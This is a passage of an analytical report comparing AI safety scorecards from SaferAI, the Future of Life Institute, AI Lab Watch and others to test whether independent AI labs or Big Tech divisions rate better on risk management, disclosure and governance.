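| G42 added to the independent labs | 21.0% | 17.2% | Independent by 3.8 |
| Without Anthropic | 17.0% | 17.2% | Big Tech by 0.2 |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | 11.7% | 17.2% | Big Tech by 5.5 |
| Without those two, but with G42 | 14.8% | 17.2% | Big Tech by 2.4 |
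| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta only | 27.7% | 20.5% | Independent by 7.2 |

The last row covers the five developers that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in model capability. It excludes Cohere and Magic, which do not compete with Google DeepMind at the frontier, so it is a fairer comparison than the first row in that respect. But the lead of 7.2 points again comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, because xAI scores lower than both Big Tech divisions in the row.

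The Big Tech divisions' scores vary much less than the independent labs' scores, ranging from 10% to 21% compared with 8% to 34%. A supporter of the funding-model hypothesis could argue that large companies produce similar, cautious documents because their lawyers and executives review them in similar ways, while a small lab's document reflects what its founders want. The scores are consistent with that idea but would look the same if Anthropic and OpenAI were just unusual.

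### SaferAI helped write the third-placed framework

G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, comes third with 24%. SaferAI's help may have made the framework better, but it also gave G42 an advantage in meeting SaferAI's criteria. Stelling and colleagues do not suggest that they marked G42 more generously.

G42's best scores include 90% for having a management committee dedicated to AI risk, where no other company scores above 25%. It also scores 90% for promising annual external audits and for describing how secure its most dangerous models would need to be. Some of the peer ceiling, particularly the 75% for governance, therefore comes from a framework that SaferAI helped to write.

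Without G42, the median stays at 18%, but the ranking looks better for Big Tech. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon then rank third to sixth, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of every other independent lab.

### What companies promise when the promise is expensive

Most Big Tech divisions have not promised to halt when their safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta each score 50% for their pause pledges, the highest score on this criterion, and the other eight companies score 25% or less. The top group therefore includes three of the five independent labs and one of the six Big Tech divisions. The pro-Big Tech version of the hypothesis predicts that Big Tech divisions should find it easier to make this promise, because a profitable parent makes it easier to delay a model.

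This counts against the prediction, but not heavily. The four pledges are weak in different ways. OpenAI promises to halt development at its highest risk threshold but does not say it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily. Meta's pledge applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from a competitor could release Meta from it. Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, but has since dropped that promise.

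The scores also track whether a company is a leading developer more closely than how it is funded. All of the five leading developers except Google DeepMind score 50% on this criterion, and none of the other seven companies does. Developers close to building dangerous models have probably faced more pressure to say when they would stop.

Big Tech does better on security. Amazon scores highest, at 74%, for measures against the theft of its models, after describing its security for nearly three pages and naming the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scores 49%, while Anthropic and OpenAI each score 40%. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing, so they already needed strong security to protect their customers' data, and their AI units can use it. This is the clearest sign in the ratings that a parent company's other business contributes to safety. Not every parent company shows this benefit,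 since Meta scores 10% and Naver 0%. Scores also vary among independent labs, with xAI at 0% after saying only that it has "appropriate" security standards.

Competition has influenced frameworks in both groups. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor built a similarly dangerous model without them, because it would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind has a steady income from search advertising, but evidently still considers what its competitors are doing. In 2025, it added a provision that lets it consider how much a release would add to the risk competitors have already created. OpenAI has a similar clause.

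### Risk governance

Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most on governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and Google DeepMind 12%. Governance is also the dimension most relevant to the argument that independent labs can build safety into their institutions.

Some of Anthropic's points come from its unusual legal form. It scores 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no other company scores above 10% on that measure. But it also does well on measures that need no special charter. It has an executive responsible for carrying out its framework (75%), and employees can report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation (90%). It promises that outsiders will review, about once a year, whether it has followed its procedures (75%). Alphabet or Amazon could adopt any of these practices without changing their ownership.

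OpenAI gets its 35% differently. SaferAI gives it 90% for its internal advisers, who review the evidence on each risky model, and 90% for its board committee, which can demand information. The board can also reverse management's decisions. Naver, a Big Tech division, also gets 90% for board oversight, because its board or risk committee makes the final decisions. A developer can therefore promise strong board oversight even if it is part of a large company.

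Google DeepMind scores poorly because its framework gives few details. An earlier version named three internal safety councils. In the version SaferAI scored, Google DeepMind replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function", and its score for advice and challenge fell. The councils may well still exist. Google DeepMind describes the framework as an addition to Google's existing safety practices, but SaferAI gives no credit for practices set out elsewhere.

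Microsoft also has a large corporate structure behind its AI work, but it scores 25%, about twice Google DeepMind's 12%. This is partly because Microsoft says that its internal auditors cover the framework and that named senior executives are responsible for the risks. Alphabet has auditors and senior executives too, so some of the difference must come from what each company chose to write down. Google DeepMind's score is therefore weak evidence that belonging to a large parent harms governance.

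The averages are similarly inconclusive. Independent labs average 23% in governance and Big Tech divisions 19%, but without Anthropic and OpenAI the independent average is 11%. Cohere and Magic score lowest of all, at 7% and 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI have used their independence to build unusual safety institutions, but other independent labs have promised very little.

### A narrower set of documents, and a lower place for Google DeepMind

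SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, scoring everything that companies had made public, including research papers and the documents that accompany new models. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's introduction to that system, explains that it graded companies out of 5 and that none came close to the "strong" level, which began above 4. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported that xAI did worst. Google DeepMind came second.

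By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only the frameworks, using the 65 criteria and the percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind dropped to fourth, behind OpenAI and Meta. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. A framework commits a company to future conduct, while a research paper may describe something it did once. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones. And the documents that accompany new models vary in detail, even within one company, which makes them hard to compare.

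These are sensible reasons, but the choice matters for a comparison of funding. A rich parent company can pay for research with no immediate commercial use. Such research could earn credit under the 2024 method, but under the 2025 method it earns credit only if the company promises in its framework to use the results. If Big Tech money improves safety mainly by funding research, SaferAI's current ratings will largely miss the effect.

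Google DeepMind's fall had other causes besides the change of scope. SaferAI changed its criteria at the same time, Meta published its framework in February 2025, after the first ratings, and OpenAI updated its own that April. Comparing ratings from a single month avoids the problem of new documents. In July 2025, SaferAI put Meta two points ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index, which counts research and testing as well as policies, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement to their own focus on explicit commitments.

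Even so, a more generous score for Google DeepMind alone could not close the gap between the groups. The company would need about 39%, more than Anthropic's score, to raise the Big Tech average to the independent labs' average.

### How stable the scores are

SaferAI used the same method to score five developers in July 2025 and again in the revised paper. Their overall scores barely changed, but some of their component scores changed more.

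| Developer | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, revised paper | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 27% | 32% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 33% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 5% | 22% |

xAI's rise in risk identification probably reflects new text. It replaced its draft framework in August 2025, and the new one includes a five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best of its kind. Its overall score still fell. The company had also weakened other commitments, for example by replacing a promise of outside safety testing with a statement that it "may" give outsiders access to certain information.

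Meta's fall of ten points is harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so the researchers probably reassessed the same text from Meta. Ten points in one dimension are worth 2.5 points overall, which is more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, so the order of those two companies means little. Anthropic and OpenAI score at least twelve points higher than every Big Tech division, so a change of this size would not remove their lead.

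### Anthropic has replaced the policy that SaferAI scored

Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in early versions, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues do not account for this in their scores, although they note that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, published a long explanation of its changes.

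The new policy would probably lose points on the pause criterion but could gain some on outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports that covers how it selects reviewers and what access they get. SaferAI gave Version 2.2 10% on having outsiders verify safeguards against misuse and 0% on promising not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Every other company also got 0% on the second measure.

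Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point, so a small change could put OpenAI ahead. The independent labs' lead in the group average is less sensitive, because Anthropic's score would have to fall by about 16 points, to 18%, to erase that lead.

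## Do other scorecards rank the two groups the same way?

The four other scorecards with enough published scores for a comparison do not consistently favour either group. Independent labs are clearly ahead in one and slightly ahead in another, the third is almost a tie, and Big Tech divisions lead in the fourth. The results are more consistent for individual companies, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scoring above Meta in all four.

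### What the four scorecards rate

The oldest of these scorecards is a rapid review from late 2023 by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published by the Leverhulme Centre, a research institute in Cambridge. The British government had just recommended 42 safety practices and asked six companies to publish their policies. The reviewers gave a policy two points for each practice it clearly met and one for each it possibly met. At the time, only Anthropic had published what would now be called a safety framework.

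*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks sixteen companies against eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counts only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

AI Lab Watch (2025) is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, and focuses on extreme risks. It rates seven companies in seven weighted categories. The scores used here are from July 13, 2025, and Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site that September.

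*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Many have little to do with safety, such as whether a company publishes how much water it used to train a model.

None of the four scorecards groups companies by funding, so the averages below are calculated from their published scores. The Transparency Index figures use each company's average across 15 major topics.

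| Scorecard | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions | Group ahead | Without the top company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | 78% (2 companies) | 64% (4) | Independent by 14 points | Independent by 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 56.0% (5) | 55.6% (9) | Independent by 0.4 | Big Tech by 6.4 |
| AI Lab Watch | 12.0% (4) | 9.7% (3) | Independent by 2.3 | Big Tech by 2.7 |
| Wan and colleagues | 38.6% (8) | 48.2% (5) | Big Tech by 9.6 | Independent by 1.6 |

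In three of the four scorecards, removing the company with the highest score puts the other group ahead. The exception is the 2023 review, where removing Anthropic leaves OpenAI as the only independent lab, and its score of 74% still beats the Big Tech average. That is only because Amazon scored 58% and Meta 48%, since Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75%.

The near tie in the second row depends on two choices. The first is leaving out Palantir and Scale AI, whose main businesses are data software and preparing training data. Counting them as independent labs would lower that group's average to 50.5%. The second is using 50% as Adobe's score. Wang and colleagues print 36.7%, but their own averages imply 50%. Using the printed score would widen the independent labs' lead to 1.9 points.

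### Research and security

AI Lab Watch gives credit for safety research, where a rich parent company's money might be expected to help. Big Tech labs average 33% in this category, slightly ahead of the independent labs' 28%. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI in research, 56% to 37%, is the largest single reason it ranks second overall, with 21% to OpenAI's 17%. Anthropic has the highest research score, at 68%.

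These numbers warrant some caution because Stein-Perlman says on the site that the scores and weights are largely judgment calls and that he endorses "the words more than the numbers." In his launch post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he calls the scorecard mostly a collection of information.

The evidence on security is mixed. Like SaferAI, the 2023 reviewers thought well of the two cloud companies. They praised Amazon's protection of its data centres and called Microsoft's security controls excellent. But Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked for published evidence that companies protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and Meta and Nvidia met none. A cloud business may help with security, but companies that have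 one don't reliably score higher.

### IBM at the top and Midjourney at the bottom

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's three editions. IBM counts as a Big Tech division because its other businesses can pay for its AI work, although it does not build frontier models. Writer and AI21 Labs, independent labs that sell AI to businesses, came next. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14, and the average was about 41.

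Midjourney, which makes an image generator and reportedly funds itself from revenue, earned no points on the 34 indicators covering the data, computing power and other resources behind its model. Under the first version of the hypothesis, it should find careful documentation fairly easy because it has no investors to hurry it. It is a clear case in which self-funding did not make a company open, but it is only one company, and an image generator raises fewer of the dangers that frontier developers test for. Its score is also weak evidence of how careful it is in private.

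Whether a company focuses on business customers predicts its transparency much better than its funding does. Wan and colleagues point out that the companies with this focus (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) disclose more than the rest. These four average 67% across the 15 topics, compared with 31% for the other nine. Customer focus accounts for about 59% of the variance in companies' averages, while funding accounts for about 5%. The researchers noticed the pattern after scoring the companies, and four companies are too few to confirm it.

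IBM and Writer may also have less reason to keep details about their computing power secret. IBM estimates that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, and Writer puts the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Companies that spend far more on computing power may see the details as a competitive advantage. The developers of the models that used the most computing power, according to outside estimates, also disclose the least about it.

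Big Tech's lead in the Transparency Index may come largely from which companies prepared their own reports. Seven did, and the researchers searched for public information about the other six. The seven averaged 55% across the topics, compared with 28% for the other six. They included four of the five Big Tech companies but only three of the eight independent labs. Among the seven, the independent labs averaged 57% and the Big Tech companies 53%. Among the other six, the independent labs averaged 28% and Alibaba, the only Big Tech company, scored 29%.

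### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues gave their six highest scores to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. The members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This gap has little to do with funding, since the members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) include companies from both groups.

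Among Forum members, the two independent labs averaged 82% and the four Big Tech companies averaged 71%. Among non-members, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI averaged 39%, slightly less than the 43% average for IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe and Apple. Membership may help a company score well, since the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet such promises. But its members are also among the largest AI developers and have more staff to write and publish documents.

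The scoring was lenient in places. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they made no audio or image models to watermark. Wang and colleagues also chose to reward helpful steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms can prevent the detection of abuse.

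In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The practices probably come from Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The researchers found that compliance varied and called for better documentation and stronger controls, particularly in risk assessment and after a model's release. eWEEK gives no scores or ranking, so its account doesn't show which group did better.

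### How closely the rankings agree

Five developers appear in all of the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's December 2025 paper, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index. The table ranks these five against each other and leaves out the other companies in each scorecard.

| Developer | SaferAI | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
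| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference between each developer's two ranks, *d*, square the differences and add them up. With *n* developers and no ties, the correlation is:

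ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

SaferAI's ranking differs from the Summer 2026 Index only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Each company's rank differs by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24), or 0.9.

SaferAI's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.7 with the Winter 2025 Index. Meta is third in SaferAI's ranking but fifth in the Index, while Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place. The squared differences are therefore 4, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1 − 36/120. Meta's rank differs most because the Winter 2025 reviewers also marked it down for things outside its framework. The correlation later rose to 0.9 because Meta overtook xAI in the Index.

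This is a weak test because it covers only five developers. If one ranking were random, the correlation would be 0.9 or higher in 5 of the 120 possible orders (about 4%) and 0.7 or higher in 14 (about 12%). Small differences in score can also change the correlations. SaferAI puts Meta only one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and swapping their ranks would raise the two correlations to 1.0 and 0.9.

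Comparisons with more companies give conflicting results. SaferAI and Wang and colleagues both rate eight of the same developers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere, and rank them similarly, with a correlation of 0.86. But Wan and colleagues rank the six companies they share with Wang and colleagues in a very different order, with a correlation of about −0.3. Wang and colleagues rank OpenAI first of the six for keeping its promises to the White House and IBM last, while Wan and colleagues rank IBM first for transparency and OpenAI fifth.

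Even if the scorecards agreed perfectly about these companies, we could infer little from them about funding. In four of the five rankings in the table, one independent lab comes first and another comes last, with both Big Tech divisions in between.

### Why agreement proves less than it seems

The scorecards share some evidence. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for one of the four indicators in Existential Safety, adding newer papers and companies that the list leaves out. The Index's reviewers assign all the grades themselves.

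This direct borrowing does not explain the correlation of 0.9. Removing both domains from the Summer 2026 Index would leave the five developers in the same order, because the gaps between their overall scores are too large for those domains to change it. The reviewers also graded Google DeepMind's safety framework above Meta's, while SaferAI rated Meta's higher. The reviewers may have judged similar evidence differently or graded newer versions of the frameworks.

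The indirect connections are harder to remove. All the scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot can do well in several of them at once. The people who design and grade them also overlap:

- Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, co-wrote the 2023 review of company policies.
- Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, which borrowed its method from an earlier edition of the Transparency Index.
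- Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, Jessica Newman of Berkeley and Robert Trager, who joined the AI Safety Index's panel in 2026, are co-authors of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

These connections are normal in a small field, and nothing suggests that the raters coordinated their scores. But people who work together are likely to share ideas about what a careful company does, so a second scorecard from them adds less evidence than one from unconnected raters would. The Transparency Index and the White House study share authors, yet their results are negatively correlated. The raters' choice of what to measure affected the results more than shared authorship did.

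### A comparison with sustainability ratings

Investors have a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six raters' scores for the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which are meant to predict something much better defined, have a correlation of 0.99.

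The correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 between AI scorecards do not show that AI safety is easier to rate than ESG performance. They compare the ranks of only five developers, some of them very far apart, while the ESG figures compare the scores of hundreds of large companies. ESG raters might also agree much more often if they ranked only five companies with very different records.

Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the raters disagreed. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing with different indicators, 38% to some raters including subjects that others ignored, and 6% to raters weighting the subjects differently.

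AI scorecards disagree for the same reasons. SaferAI, for example, differs in scope because it uses a narrower set of documents. Weights make little difference in at least one scorecard, AI Lab Watch. It gives risk assessment 27% of the total and planning 6%, but weighting all seven categories equally would change the order of the companies only by bringing xAI level with Meta. The independent labs' lead would grow from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

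ESG raters also tended to score a firm highly in every category if they scored it highly in one. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the firm and the category. A similar effect could raise Anthropic's grades in the AI Safety Index, where one reviewer may grade a company in several domains. Outsiders cannot test for it without the individual reviewers' grades.

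Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information, especially about stock returns, even though raters disagree. They oppose making all raters use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

ESG raters agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. SaferAI and the Summer 2026 Index also agree less on governance. Their correlation for the five developers they both rate is 0.6 on governance alone, down from 0.9 overall, mainly because SaferAI ranks Google DeepMind last and the Index ranks it third. Both still rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so they differ only on the order of the two Big Tech divisions and xAI.

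## Do the ratings measure safety practice or disclosure?

The ratings mostly measure what companies disclose and promise. Because raters work from outside, they can check a company's claims only where independent testers, courts or journalists have also looked. In the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, more than half of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind came from the two domains that cover legal form, whistleblowing, openness and political positions. Without those domains, Google DeepMind would have been level with OpenAI.

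### What raters can see

The Future of Life Institute cannot independently check companies' claims, and it struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that simply publishes little. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting their model weights from theft. Its Index therefore leaves out this investment and instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

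SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and that outsiders cannot tell which without an independent audit. A careful company can therefore score below a careless one because it published less. Stelling and colleagues defend their method by arguing that companies should publish the practices it covers. On this view, a low score is a fair criticism of the framework, even if the company is more careful than the document suggests.

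Some of the Index's evidence comes from outside the companies. Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are results on external safety benchmarks, and much of the evidence on incidents and whistleblowers comes from press reports. But when only the company knows the facts, its own statements can weigh heavily in its rating.

Google's whistleblowing policy is rated about as highly as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although only theirs are public. The Institute rates these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether employees can report concerns anonymously, and gives 0 where it has no information. Anthropic averages 5.7, OpenAI 5.4, and Google 5.6 based on its survey answers. Google gets 10 for protecting employees who go to the media after internal channels have failed, while OpenAI gets 5 and Anthropic 0. Google may well deserve its marks, but outsiders can't check them against the policy.

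### Does answering the survey raise a score?

Meta and xAI look like a natural test of whether disclosure affects the ratings. Meta did not answer the Institute's survey for Winter 2025 but did for Summer 2026, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI answered for Winter 2025 but not for Summer 2026, the first time it had failed to respond, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Axios reported that Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

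Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide another test because they did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for Summer 2025 but did answer that winter. The institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered for the summer. The two additions brought the total to five of the eight companies, which Fortune (2025) also reports.

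| Developer | Summer to Winter 2025 | Survey in Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Survey in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.03 | Newly answered | −0.01 | Answered again |
| Google DeepMind | +0.32 | Newly answered | −0.07 | Answered again |
| OpenAI | +0.21 | Answered again | −0.03 | Answered again |
| Z.ai | +0.50 | Answered again | −0.24 | Answered again |
| xAI | −0.06 | Answered again | −0.52 | Stopped |
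| Meta | +0.04 | No answer | +0.22 | Newly answered |
| DeepSeek | +0.65 | No answer | −0.55 | No answer |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No answer | −0.11 | No answer |

The two tests give different results. In Summer 2026, Meta was the only company whose score rose, and xAI had one of the two largest falls. But in Winter 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gained only about 0.18 points on average after they began to answer, while the other five companies gained 0.27. DeepSeek, which answered neither time, rose more than any company that answered and then fell slightly more than xAI.

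The direct credit for answering the survey is also too small to explain the moves. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists thorough survey answers among one company's merits, but survey engagement is now one of ten indicators in a domain worth a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weights the ten equally, raising that indicator from the lowest possible mark to the highest adds 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Any larger effect from answering has to come from what a company reveals in its answers.

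Meta gave reviewers other reasons to raise its grades. It published a new version of its framework that explains in more detail how its models could cause harm and adds provisions on losing control of them. It also ran more internal and external tests. Reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

Meta's score rose in four domains, all of which depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. In Current Harms, the domain with the most outside evidence, Meta's score fell from 1.33 to a D- (below 1.0). The Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use to that domain, so the new method may explain part of the fall. Even so, Meta's overall rise does not show that its products became safer.

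The scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, can explain a drop of at most 0.10 in xAI's overall score through the Current Harms domain, where the company scored only 0.57 in Winter 2025. Reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated large amounts of child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to undress others, including minors, in images.

xAI lost more in Information Sharing, where it went from 2.20 to a D, and in Governance & Accountability, where it went from 1.20 to an F. Given the range of scores each letter covers, these two falls took between 0.23 and 0.40 points off its overall score. Not answering the survey may have contributed. However, the Institute reused xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing, so the company did not lose all the benefit of having answered before. Reviewers also criticised its framework for not saying who makes decisions, and the company for its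 silence on most policy questions. xAI had a new owner by then as well.

Answering the survey probably helps a company that has something good to report that it has not already published. The effect is too small or too irregular to distinguish from the usual changes in scores between editions. It also gives neither group a clear advantage, since three of the six independent labs and two of the three Big Tech divisions answered for Summer 2026.

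### One indicator grades ownership itself

The Index gives companies credit for their legal form, so using it to test whether independence helps is partly circular. The Future of Life Institute includes this indicator because an ordinary for-profit structure may legally require managers to put shareholders' returns first, which is close to what the test is meant to find out.

Google DeepMind's entire entry for this indicator in the reviewers' evidence is "For-profit company (part of Google)". Anthropic's entry describes its public benefit purpose and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's describes the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have the same entry as Meta and Alibaba, "For-profit company". xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, in May 2024, but was still claiming that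 status in court a year later. The indicator therefore helps only two of the six independent labs.

The Institute does not publish a grade for each indicator, so the nearest available check is to remove the whole governance domain. For Summer 2026, this means converting the domain letters into points:

- Anthropic's six domains convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, an average of 2.55. Without the 3.0 for governance, the average is 2.46.
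- Google DeepMind's convert to 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7, an average of 1.95. Without the 1.7 for governance, the average is 2.00.

Anthropic's lead shrinks from 0.60 to 0.46. These figures are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores. Anthropic's actual lead was 0.65.

The overall scores allow a more precise estimate. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is the average of its six domain scores, so they add up to about 15.96. Its B in governance stands for a score between 3.0 and 3.3, which means its other five domains average between 2.53 and 2.59. The same calculation for Google DeepMind gives an average between 2.01 and 2.07. Without governance, Anthropic was therefore ahead by between 0.45 and 0.6 points, allowing for rounding.

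The Future of Life Institute published exact domain scores for Winter 2025, and these give a similar result. Anthropic's lead falls from 0.60 to 0.51 when governance is excluded, so most of the lead comes from other domains. Legal structure by itself probably accounts for even less of the lead than governance as a whole, because most of the governance domain concerns whistleblowing.

### Credit for signatures and public positions

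Seven of the ten Information Sharing indicators record what a company has signed, answered or supported, not how it builds or tests its models. Two of the seven cover whether its leaders acknowledge extreme risks and what position it takes on AI laws. The other five cover things that are easy to count.

| What the company or its leaders did | Independent labs (of 6) | Big Tech divisions (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
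| Reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | 2 | 1 |
| Signed the whole EU code of practice | 3 | 1 |
| Signed the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit | 5 | 2 |
| Answered the Institute's survey | 3 | 2 |
| Endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence | 1 | 0 |
| **Share of all possible credits** | 47% | 40% |

These five indicators slightly favour the independent labs. The count gives xAI no credit for signing only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. It also includes the three Chinese companies in the G7 row, although none of them is based in a G7 country.

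The indicator on AI laws favours Anthropic more than independent labs in general, since reviewers found both OpenAI, another independent lab, and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety legislation than Anthropic. Mistral, also independent, was the most dismissive company on the indicator about extreme risks.

Mistral is another example of how little signing a commitment can mean. It signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, but it still has no published safety framework and received an F in every domain except Information Sharing, where it got a D-.

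A stricter test is to remove Information Sharing along with governance. The Winter 2025 scores allow an exact calculation.

| Lead in Winter 2025 | All six domains | Without governance | Without governance and information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over Google DeepMind | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI over Google DeepMind | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Independent labs over Big Tech divisions | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

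On the other four domains alone (risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety), Anthropic still leads, but by less than half as much, and OpenAI's lead disappears. The effect appears smaller in the Summer 2026 letter grades, where Anthropic is still about 0.4 points ahead of Google DeepMind and OpenAI is about 0.15 ahead. Big Tech's lead in the group averages is about 0.2 with or without the two excluded domains.

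This test goes too far in one respect, because some disclosure is a safety practice. When a company reports incidents or publishes the instructions it gives its models, outsiders can find problems its own staff missed. So at least some of Anthropic's credit for openness reflects safety practice rather than public relations. Still, a company can be very open about a model it has not tested well.

### When companies do not keep their promises

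Companies in both groups have released models before telling the public how they tested them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share its test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 before publishing the model's safety information.

xAI also changed the promise itself. Its draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained those limits. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so it can lower a score for removing a promise but not for failing to keep one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings could even encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation.

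The Index can take conduct into account, because its reviewers also see press reports and court cases. They thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. Meta, for example, averages 4.7 out of 10 for the quality of its policy. But it obtained a ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

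The list includes all three Big Tech divisions but only one of the six independent labs. The comparison is unfair to Big Tech because reviewers see a division's record together with that of its parent, which may employ far more people than an independent lab. Two of the Google cases involve a sales employee, whose claims a tribunal dismissed, and a former cloud director, neither of whom worked on AI. The Alibaba case dates from 2021 and concerns a sexual assault complaint. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases, and reviewers disagreed about whether to give them credit for that. Their employees may be content, or may have had no safe way to complain.

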